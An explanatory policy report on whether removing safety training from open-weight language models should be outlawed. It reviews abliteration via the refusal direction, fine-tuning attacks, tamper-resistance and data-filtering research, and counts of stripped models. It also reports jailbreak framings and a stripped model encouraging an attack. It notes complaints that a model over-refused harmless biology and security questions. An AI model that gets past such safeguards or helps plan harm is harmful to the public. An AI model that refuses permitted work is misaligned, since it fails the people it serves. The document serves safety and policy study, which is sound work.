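# Should stripping safety training from open-weight models be outlawed?

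## What is safety training, and what does it mean to strip it?

In safety training, the developer of an AI language model teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Some developers publish their finished models for anyone to download, and people who download one can undo this training. Doing so deliberately is called *stripping* the model. A stripped model will answer nearly anything, and if it runs on its owner's computer, no company sees what the owner asks. People use stripped models for scams and pornography, but also for security research, and lawmakers have begun to ask what, if anything, to do about them.

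### Weights, closed and open

A language model produces text one small piece at a time by computing which piece should come next. This computation depends on the model's *weights*, a long list of numbers that NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* compares to the knobs and dials in a machine. Training adjusts those numbers to improve the output. After training, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with the file containing them and enough computing power can run, copy and change it.

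The developer of a *closed model*, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have released some. Users can download the weights from a *model hub*, a website such as Hugging Face that hosts models. Those who lack the hardware for a large model can pay an *inference provider*, a company that runs models for customers on its own servers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that, either way, people can use and modify the model without oversight or control by the developer.

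The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits open weights with more transparency, wider testing for flaws and a less concentrated market. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that they distribute power and make safety research easier. A law against stripping is appealing partly because it seems to preserve these benefits, since it would forbid one use of the weights but not their publication.

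### How a model learns to refuse

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a passage fluently but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse them. It has also picked up whatever the text contained. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at this point as holding general knowledge and representations of harmful content in the same parameters.

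Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on chosen data. They show it good answers to imitate and adjust it towards the answers people prefer. Safety training uses the same techniques for a narrower purpose. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes it as a normal step before release, meant to ensure that the model refuses harmful requests. According to Guo and colleagues, this step adds little knowledge. The model can already represent a request as harmful, and safety training connects that representation to a refusal. The dangerous knowledge remains in the model, so removing the refusals can make it accessible again.

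Safety-trained models still comply with some harmful requests, and some users complain of *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless or legitimate requests. Developers also differ widely in how much safety training they do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests in which the nonprofit SaferAI gave offensive hacking tasks and sensitive biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, though nobody had stripped its safety training. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. A ban on stripping would not address models that rarely refuse to begin with.

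### What does not travel with the download

Refusals are only one layer of protection around a closed model. The company that hosts it can also run filters, which are separate programs that screen each question for malicious intent and check each answer before the user sees it. Because the company controls all access to the model, it can watch for misuse and cut people off. According to an *MIT Technology Review* article that *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised, Anthropic screens questions to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts.

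These outer layers matter most when misuse could do the most harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such help is usually called *uplift*, meaning the help a model gives a person beyond what they could get from ordinary sources.

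A downloaded model does not include the hosting company's layers of protection. Z.ai can guard its own hosted service, but someone who runs the weights at home does not use that service. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks this is worth doing because a filter still prevents accidents and stops unsophisticated misusers. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass such an add-on. The developer also cannot take back a release, since halting downloads slows the spread but does not affect the copies people already have.

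An open-weight model keeps only the protection that its developer built into the weights. This is mostly safety training, but sometimes the developer has also filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining text, leaving gaps in the model's knowledge. Researchers are trying to build *tamper-resistant safeguards*, which are meant to survive later changes to the weights. The aim, according to the *Framework*, is to make removing them closer in effort to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

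### What counts as stripping

Stripping safety training means deliberately altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. Some people do this by fine-tuning the model on data chosen for the purpose. A newer method, popularly called *abliteration*, needs no retraining. It suppresses the *refusal direction*, a pattern in the model's internal activity on which its refusals largely depend. NPR reported in May 2026 that anyone with a cheap laptop could now do this work, which once required a senior specialist.

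A *jailbreak prompt* is a cleverly worded request that gets an answer the model would normally refuse to give. Users have posed forbidden questions as poems or buried them in dense academic prose. Unlike stripping, a jailbreak prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the model refuses again when the next request is plainly worded. On a hosted service, the company may also notice the trick and block it. Jailbreak prompts work on closed models too, whose weights outsiders cannot change. People often conflate the two methods in public debate. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), a US congressional page that reprints a news article, uses "jailbroken" for models whose guardrails someone has removed from the weights. If a statute used the word this way, readers could not be sure whether it also covered jailbreak prompts.

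Deliberate stripping is harder to distinguish from accidental damage. Businesses and researchers often fine-tune models to make them better at tasks such as coding or answering specialist questions. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on just 100 harmless examples, then gave them harmful requests from a standard test. The share of unsafe answers, as judged by another language model, rose from almost zero to as high as 85.7%. The models' abilities suffered far less, with accuracy on a set of science questions falling by only about 10%. The refusals were also easy to restore with a few safety examples. Starting the model's reply with a stock refusal phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights.

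Someone who tunes a model for an innocent purpose may therefore end up with one that behaves much like a stripped model, and may never find out. It might not be possible to tell from the weights alone whether the safety training was removed on purpose. This makes the word "deliberately" important to the definition, and an offence that left it out would cover a lot of ordinary engineering.

Two other kinds of model also answer freely, though no one has stripped them. A base model has not yet learned to refuse. A *helpful-only model* is trained by its developer to follow instructions but not to refuse, usually for internal testing. A person who wanted an unrestricted model could in principle take a published base model and train it to follow instructions, without having to remove any safety training. The definition of stripping leaves open whether this is different in substance.

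### "Uncensored" and "safety-stripped"

The people who make these models tend to call them "uncensored". The word implies that a refusal is censorship and that removing it restores something to the user. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool that automates abliteration, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. "Safety-stripped" implies instead that somebody removed a protection the developer had put in. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of altered models, uses "uncensored" in its title and the more clinical "safety-modified" in its summary.

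People who call safety-trained models "censored" do not always oppose safety training. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, regards stripped models as a danger, yet it calls ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude "censored". It calls a model "uncensored" if it is less likely to refuse, and "abliterated" if it has no guardrails at all. This is a little confusing, because abliteration is a method of stripping a model, not a measure of how far it has been stripped, and fine-tuning can also strip a model.

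### Why the question is live

Whether open-weight models refuse harmful requests matters more now that the models are no longer weak. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days they trailed the best closed models. He scored each open-weight model on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

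Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a UK government estimate of four to seven months for hacking ability. All of these estimates compare models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

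The lag between closed and open models has not shrunk steadily. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. The capabilities of the leading models have changed more than the lag, and open models match them a few months later. If that pattern holds, by about the spring of 2027 people will be able to download models that can do much of what the best closed models do behind filters and account checks in December 2026, and strip their safety training.

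On 22 April 2026, NCITE and the House Committee on Homeland Security held a closed-door session in which members of the House typed questions into stripped American and foreign models whose names were concealed. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. NCITE had also asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington. The ordinary model declined, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. In its account of the session, NCITE (2026) stressed how easily people can get these tools. At a second NCITE demonstration on 1 September, a staffer who had obtained a plan for a terrorist attack asked the model "Should I do this?" and it answered yes.

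The sessions showed that stripped models comply with harmful requests and that some encourage the user. They are weaker evidence of danger, because a model's plan for a massacre is shocking even if it wouldn't work. Representative Gabe Evans said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but a fluent answer can easily be wrong, and the published accounts don't mention anyone checking whether the answers were accurate or would help someone cause harm.

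Whether stripping should be a crime depends partly on why safety training is so easy to remove, since there would be much less need for a law if developers could prevent its removal. It also depends on how many stripped models are in use and what harm people have done with them. Lawmakers would have to weigh that harm against the loss of research, because a broad ban would also stop researchers who remove safeguards in order to study them.

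Some of this conduct may already be illegal under existing statutes such as *anti-circumvention law*, which forbids people to defeat a technical protection or supply the means to do so. A new offence would have to specify the forbidden act, such as altering the weights, sharing the result or publishing the tool, and the police would need a way to detect what people do on private computers. Courts might treat parts of such a ban as a restriction on speech, and critics like Weidmann would object that the ban gives legal force to a company's choice of what a model may discuss. A *research exemption*, which permits specified research that the ban would otherwise forbid, could protect scientists if lawmakers can define who qualifies. Duties on developers, model hubs and inference providers might prevent more harm than any offence aimed at the person who does the stripping.

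## Why does safety training come off, and can it be made to stay?

Safety training comes off easily because it changes how a model uses its knowledge much more than the knowledge itself. Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove, but these attempts have mostly failed. They can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that less of it is available if someone strips the safety training. This works better, but it does not protect against every kind of misuse, and researchers have tested it mainly on small models.

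### Why a model can lose its refusals and keep its abilities

While a model processes a request, each stage of the computation produces thousands of intermediate numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a pattern of change across many of the numbers. Researchers can strengthen or suppress a direction to see how the model's behaviour changes.

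*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified a direction for refusal in each of 13 popular open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Suppressing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. Suppression alone might have worked by damaging the models in some general way, but because adding the direction also causes refusals, it looks much more like the mechanism behind them.

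Later work found that more than one direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cone-shaped regions of refusal directions, with up to five dimensions, in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, including some where the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague, and found that they had distinct directions. Suppressing one direction left other components of refusal in place. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This complexity doesn't seem to protect the model, since refusals still largely depend on a small part of its internal activity.

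Refusing is also separate from recognising harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that located the two in different directions inside the model. A jailbreak prompt can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This fits Guo and colleagues' account, in which safety training connects an existing representation of harm to a refusal. Stripping safety training breaks that connection and can leave both the representation of harm and the ability to refuse intact.

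Fine-tuning also removes refusals cheaply, probably because fine-tuning of any sort tends to have shallow effects. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model already had, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive whatever the wrapper hid. If safety training is such a wrapper, the developer adds it by fine-tuning, and someone who wants to strip the model can later remove it the same way.

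### Losing safety training by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that people can weaken a model's safety training without meaning to. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can have this effect, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data does. They warned that even impeccable safety training may not survive a customer's fine-tuning.

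*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much more damage deliberate tampering does than harmless fine-tuning. The researchers scored models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate tampering. The accidental effect is large enough to matter, although 0.35 probably overstates what happens in an ordinary office, because the researchers searched for the versions of harmless fine-tuning that did the most damage.

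Durable safeguards are harder to design because they must still let the model learn new things. Businesses choose open-weight models partly because they can adapt them, so a safeguard that blocked all further training would remove much of the reason for publishing the weights. The safeguard must also survive both deliberate attempts to remove it and innocent changes to the model.

### Training against simulated tampering

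One way to build such a safeguard is to train the model against simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how much of the safeguard it would destroy, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would do less damage. After hundreds of rounds, fine-tuning should no longer quickly restore the dangerous behaviour.

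Overwriting the weights with random noise would also defeat an attacker, so the training has to preserve the model's usefulness at the same time. TAR looks for the weights, written $\theta$, that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}} \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \cdot L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term measures how unsafe the model is *after* an attack, averaged over many simulated attacks. The second term grows if the model gets worse at ordinary text or if its internal activity on that text drifts from what it was before. The two $\lambda$s set how much each goal counts. Raising $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ gives more weight to resistance but may reduce the model's ability more.

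Whether safety training survives an attack depends a lot on how the developer measures safety after the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried rewarding the model for making the attacker's training go badly. The model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), but the attacker then quickly recovered. They did better by rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions over many possible next words, which held up throughout the simulated attack.

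TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B Instruct with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores 25%. On biology, the undefended model scored 70.5%. An established form of *unlearning* (training a finished model to lose particular knowledge) lowered this to 31.2%, but fine-tuning attacks brought the average back up to 64.9%. With TAR, the average after 26 attacks, typically of 500 steps, was 35.2%. However, TAR also considerably reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

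Those figures concern knowledge, whereas stripping removes refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues also applied TAR to refusals, and it helped much less. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to jailbreak prompts 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The researchers acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some attacks unlike those used in training, though they expected later work to fix this.

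Hossain and colleagues tested several published defences of this kind, including TAR, and found that none withstood their full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. The TAR model they tested scored only about 18% on a demanding test of general knowledge before any attack, against about 45% for the undefended version. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

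*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes a wide gap between the results that inventors of defences report and those that other people find. The inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Independent testers have found that the best methods withstand several hundred training steps. One reason may be that developers train each defence against a narrow class of attacks, while attackers can try others. Developers also have to finish a defence before they publish the weights, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like.

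### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Filtering the pretraining text avoids part of this problem. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals will not reveal it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by removing material related to biological weapons from the training text, then training 6.9-billion-parameter models on it from scratch.

Their filter had two stages, because carefully inspecting hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of computing power. A simple program first searched each document for terms from a blocklist. More than 90% of documents passed and needed no further checks. A small language model then read the rest and judged whether they contained the unwanted kind of biology or merely used some of the same words. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped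 the second stage and discarded every document that the blocklist caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of a test of biothreat-related knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly defeated *circuit breaking*, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes a forbidden topic.

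This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive the release of the weights, but the threshold is lower than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more, and Casper and colleagues think such attacks might cost only tens of dollars. The greater obstacle may be finding the right text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing research collection whose creators had spent more than $200,000 on the datasets and tests, and had deliberately kept the material fairly harmless. A dangerous collection would probably require experts' help, and nobody knows how large or how good it would have to be.

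A filtered model can also use information that it did not learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a paper's abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that when a model can find the information by searching, a person could often find it the same way, so the model may add little. This is a fair point about a single paper, but it is weaker for a project that requires finding, judging and combining many papers, which experts do much better than novices. Casper and colleagues suspect that models that have learned more about a subject have a similar advantage over those that have learned less, but they knew of no direct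 test in large models.

Perhaps the most important limit of filtering training data is that it can remove a model's knowledge but not its willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better than unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request does not depend on any particular fact. A stripped model that was trained on filtered data will still try to help with a biological weapon, but it will do so badly. It can still write a threatening letter or a convincing scam, which takes only ordinary fluency. Hacking is an awkward case because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

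Filtering can also fail in practice. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which it made little difference to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It is hard to tell why, because developers seldom publish how much they filtered or how.

### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents from the training data is crude, because a useful article may contain one dangerous paragraph and the developer must either drop the article or keep the paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they trained were too small to do anything dangerous enough to measure.

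Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, it was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. Both methods had larger effects on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry people are hundreds of times larger. The token-filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, refusing them about twice as often as the unfiltered one. Some researchers had feared the opposite, because they thought a model must understand a subject before it can reliably decline to discuss it.

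In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi did more than filter out medical documents. At regular intervals during pretraining, they also adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting a sample of the documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, this suppression raised the amount from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million, about twentyfold. For their smallest model, the increase was only threefold. Knowledge of biology, the closest subject they wanted to keep, suffered somewhat, and general knowledge much less.

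Every model attacked still reached the level of the unfiltered model. Two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, only 0.01% of the text used to pretrain that model. An attacker with a modest collection of medical papers could supply that much text.

Filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study but withstood 300 million in the study by O'Brien and colleagues. The two studies used different tests. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, while O'Brien and colleagues asked it factual questions about biological threats. A model can probably pick up a field's vocabulary and style long before it learns many facts, so Glarou and Jaggi's figures may understate how long useful expertise takes to return. The studies also differed in model size and subject. Neither shows how a filtered version of a leading open-weight model would behave.

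*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another option, concentrating sensitive knowledge in a small part of the model during training and removing that part before public release. The developer could keep the complete model for trusted users, such as researchers who need the missing abilities. The paper also reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Other researchers then fine-tuned it on those genomes and improved some of the abilities that the omission was meant to prevent. Filtering training data is weakest when the missing material is easy to obtain elsewhere.

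### What the strength of the lock means for a ban

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, calls built-in safeguards promising but "early-stage and technically demanding". That assessment is too generous for refusals. Almost nothing technical prevents people from removing them once a model is downloaded, so a ban on stripping would have to deter people who could otherwise do it easily.

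A ban on stripping safety training is harder to justify and enforce when the training is easy to remove. Breaking a strong lock takes effort, which is good evidence of intent and distinguishes the person who broke it from ordinary users. The loss of a model's refusals is not such evidence, because innocent fine-tuning can weaken refusals too. Prosecutors would have to prove intent from other evidence, such as messages, the choice of training data or how the person advertised the model. A defendant could also reasonably ask why the law should protect a safeguard that its developer knew would not last.

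If stripping safety training took rare expertise and expensive data, most of the people who do it now could not, and a ban would do little more to stop them. Tamirisa and colleagues did not try to stop an attacker who could spend a large fraction of the original training budget, because such an attacker could instead train a model without safeguards, which a ban on stripping would not prevent.

The law might be most useful somewhere between these extremes. Someone needs to strip a model only once, after which anyone can copy it. A safeguard that defeats 99 people out of 100 therefore achieves little if the last one publishes the result, and a rule against publishing it could preserve some of the benefit. Stronger safeguards would also come too late for models that people have already downloaded, but a ban could in principle cover these. This is one advantage a ban has over any technical fix,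 including one encouraged by a rule that developers must test their safeguards before release.

Filtering training data also makes the offence harder to define. Suppose a developer publishes a model that was trained without material on dangerous viruses and that also refuses to discuss them. Someone who removes the refusals has stripped the model but gained little. Someone who trains it on the missing virology may have done something much more dangerous without stripping it, if it still refuses most harmful requests. A third person might leave the weights alone and give the model the relevant papers as input. An offence defined by the loss of refusals would cover only the first person.

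## How common are stripped models, and what harm have they done?

Anyone can download thousands of stripped models, and those researchers have tested comply with most harmful requests. There is much less evidence about what people do with them. It is hard to find a documented attack or crime in which a stripped model clearly played a part, and harder to show that the harm would not have happened without the model.

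People debating this issue in public tend to confuse how common stripped models are with how much harm they have done. A download count does not show what anyone asked the model, and the person asking may be a researcher or just curious.

### How many there are

In the most thorough count, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for 18 terms that people commonly use to advertise models without safeguards, then excluded image generators and other non-text systems. This left 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. That was roughly 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time.

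Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of these models. By comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular small model from Alibaba, had 38.4 million on its own. The number of users could be lower than the number of downloads, because someone who rents a new cloud machine every day may download the same model each time. It could also be higher, because an inference provider can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and Hugging Face had no download figures for about a tenth of the repositories.

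The number of repositories probably overstates the number of distinct stripped models, because many repositories hold compressed copies of a model that somebody else altered. The search terms also included "roleplay", and a model built for role-play may still refuse many requests. Sokhansanj tested only 20 of the models, so the count is of models whose names or descriptions suggest weaker safeguards.

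Later counts are lower, but they don't show a decline. NCITE put the number at over 6,000 in 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 on Hugging Face in July of that year. That figure covers models with any of three tags, a much narrower search than Sokhansanj's 18 terms. Only a repeat of the 2025 search would show a trend. In that study, the number of new models per month grew fastest in late 2024, in waves that followed popular releases, and the growth had slowed by mid-2025.

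Stripped models have become more capable. In 2025 the most common size was about 8 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a mid-range gaming graphics card. By November 2026, Stokel-Walker had found people offering unrestricted versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, which are among the strongest open-weight models. Few people can run such models at home. Kimi K3, an earlier version of K3.1, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

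### Who makes them, and why

A few accounts supply most of the downloads. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts hosted 54% of the repositories and received 85.8% of the downloads, and the top five received 60.6%. They appear to be run by individuals or small teams who have made the work routine. Some mainly repackage models that others have altered, so the number of people who do the stripping could be larger or smaller than the number of accounts. Sokhansanj tried to identify one prominent supplier from company records but could not be certain of the name.

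Their motives vary. Weidmann, who objects to refusals as censorship, told Stokel-Walker that stripping "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. Some users want sexual or violent fiction that ordinary models won't write. Security testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, need a model that will help them do it. Stokel-Walker also found models marketed specifically for offensive hacking. One model's creators said they had tested it by generating working ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A legitimate tester and a criminal could both want that model, so its marketing doesn't show whether it is meant for testing or crime. Hugging Face removed one such model in October 2026 but left others up.

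Publishing a stripped model helps people who could not or would not make one. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering everyone a model with them already removed is different. Even Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction is the basis for abliteration, said he felt "a bit torn" about these models.

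Some people now sell access to stripped models. Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025, shares its name with a method of stripping them and advertises AI that "doesn't say no". On 31 August 2026 it launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3, weeks after Z.ai released the original. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes its likely customers as developers tired of over-refusal. There were plenty of them that summer, since many customers had complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology and computer security.

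Abliteration advertises that its process leaves the model's other abilities unchanged, but stripping can measurably degrade a large model. The company also told Wright that its models still refuse to write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

Customers of a service like this don't need their own expensive hardware to run a model of this size. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. But a hosted service, unlike a private computer, has an operator who could cut off people who misuse it.

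### Whether they help when asked

Sokhansanj gave 20 modified models and five ordinary ones harmful requests on topics including election disinformation, crime and harassment. The modified models complied 74.1% of the time and the ordinary ones 18.8%. Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

The study's term for this, "complete safety inversion", is a bit strong, since the modified models still failed to comply about a quarter of the time. The five ordinary models were also not the originals of the 20 modified ones, so the difference does not isolate the effect of stripping. Another language model graded the answers, and a vague answer with no real guidance still counted as compliance.

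In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, piloted a more specialised test, its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, by grading nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two were stripped models published by third parties, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

The ordinary models did poorly too. Across the whole pilot, only 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% opened with a warning about the danger but then supplied the content. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about topics such as avoiding detection. They complied 17% of the time when the user admitted to a harmful aim, and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be a researcher and asked for the same thing. A would-be attacker who is willing to lie therefore gets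 a fair amount of help from models that still have their safety training.

The organisation regards its figures as lower bounds because it sent each request only once, in a single message without a jailbreak prompt. That is reasonable for the ordinary models, which might comply more often if a user persisted. But a stripped model that already complies with every request can't comply more often, so the pilot may exaggerate the difference a persistent user would find between the two. The pilot also tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had listed, and two stripped models are too few to represent thousands.

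A model that complies with a harmful request can still give wrong answers, so Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure uplift. It ran automated web searches for each request to collect what a competent person might find in a similar time, then graded what the model added. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond the search results. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. One answer is a low bar, since each model gave about 90 responses in all, but the test does address the common objection that everything a model says is already online. At least 13 of the 15 models that went beyond the search results still had their safety training.

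### Multiplying willingness by knowledge

A model needs both knowledge and willingness to be dangerous. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, combines them in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025). It takes the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that a model answers correctly, and multiplies this by the rate at which the model complies with dangerous biology requests:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

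The *safety gap* is how much this product rises when someone removes the safeguards. The table shows an example with invented numbers. For simplicity, accuracy in this example stays the same after stripping.

| Invented model | Accuracy | Compliance before | Compliance after | Capability before | Capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 10% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
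| Large | 80% | 10% | 90% | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Large, rarely refuses | 80% | 85% | 95% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

The small and large models in the first two rows refuse equally often, and stripping changes their behaviour by the same amount. The large model's gap is twice as big because the model is twice as capable. FAR.AI found this pattern in Meta's Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Larger models answered more questions correctly, and models of every size became much more compliant without their safeguards, so the gap widened with size. If this holds for newer models, stripping will have greater consequences as open-weight models improve, even if it gets no easier.

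The model in the last row has the smallest safety gap but is the most dangerous one to publish. Stripping it adds little danger because it already refused few requests. The safety gap is therefore a rough measure of what a ban on stripping could preserve, but a poor measure of how dangerous a model is overall.

The measure is crude in other ways too. A model that refuses nothing and guesses at random would score 0.25, because each question has four possible answers. The formula also treats knowledge and willingness as independent, although a model might know less about the subjects it refuses to discuss. Answering test questions about biology is also very different from making a weapon in a laboratory. FAR.AI acknowledges that its question sets are small and that it tried only two ways of removing safeguards.

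### Models that need little stripping

GLM-5.3 resembles the case in the last row of the table. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that the model can build complete *exploits* (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

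According to Stokel-Walker, the study also found that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 72% of the time, but a model that fails on a difficult flaw will probably fail on it again. Known flaws are easier to defend against because software makers may already have fixed them, but many people are slow to install the fixes.

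In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. That result can't be compared directly with the 64% to 100% because the tests differed. Still, it suggests that stripping GLM-5.3 mostly saves an attacker some effort. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards are better, but Fasano and colleagues also say GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

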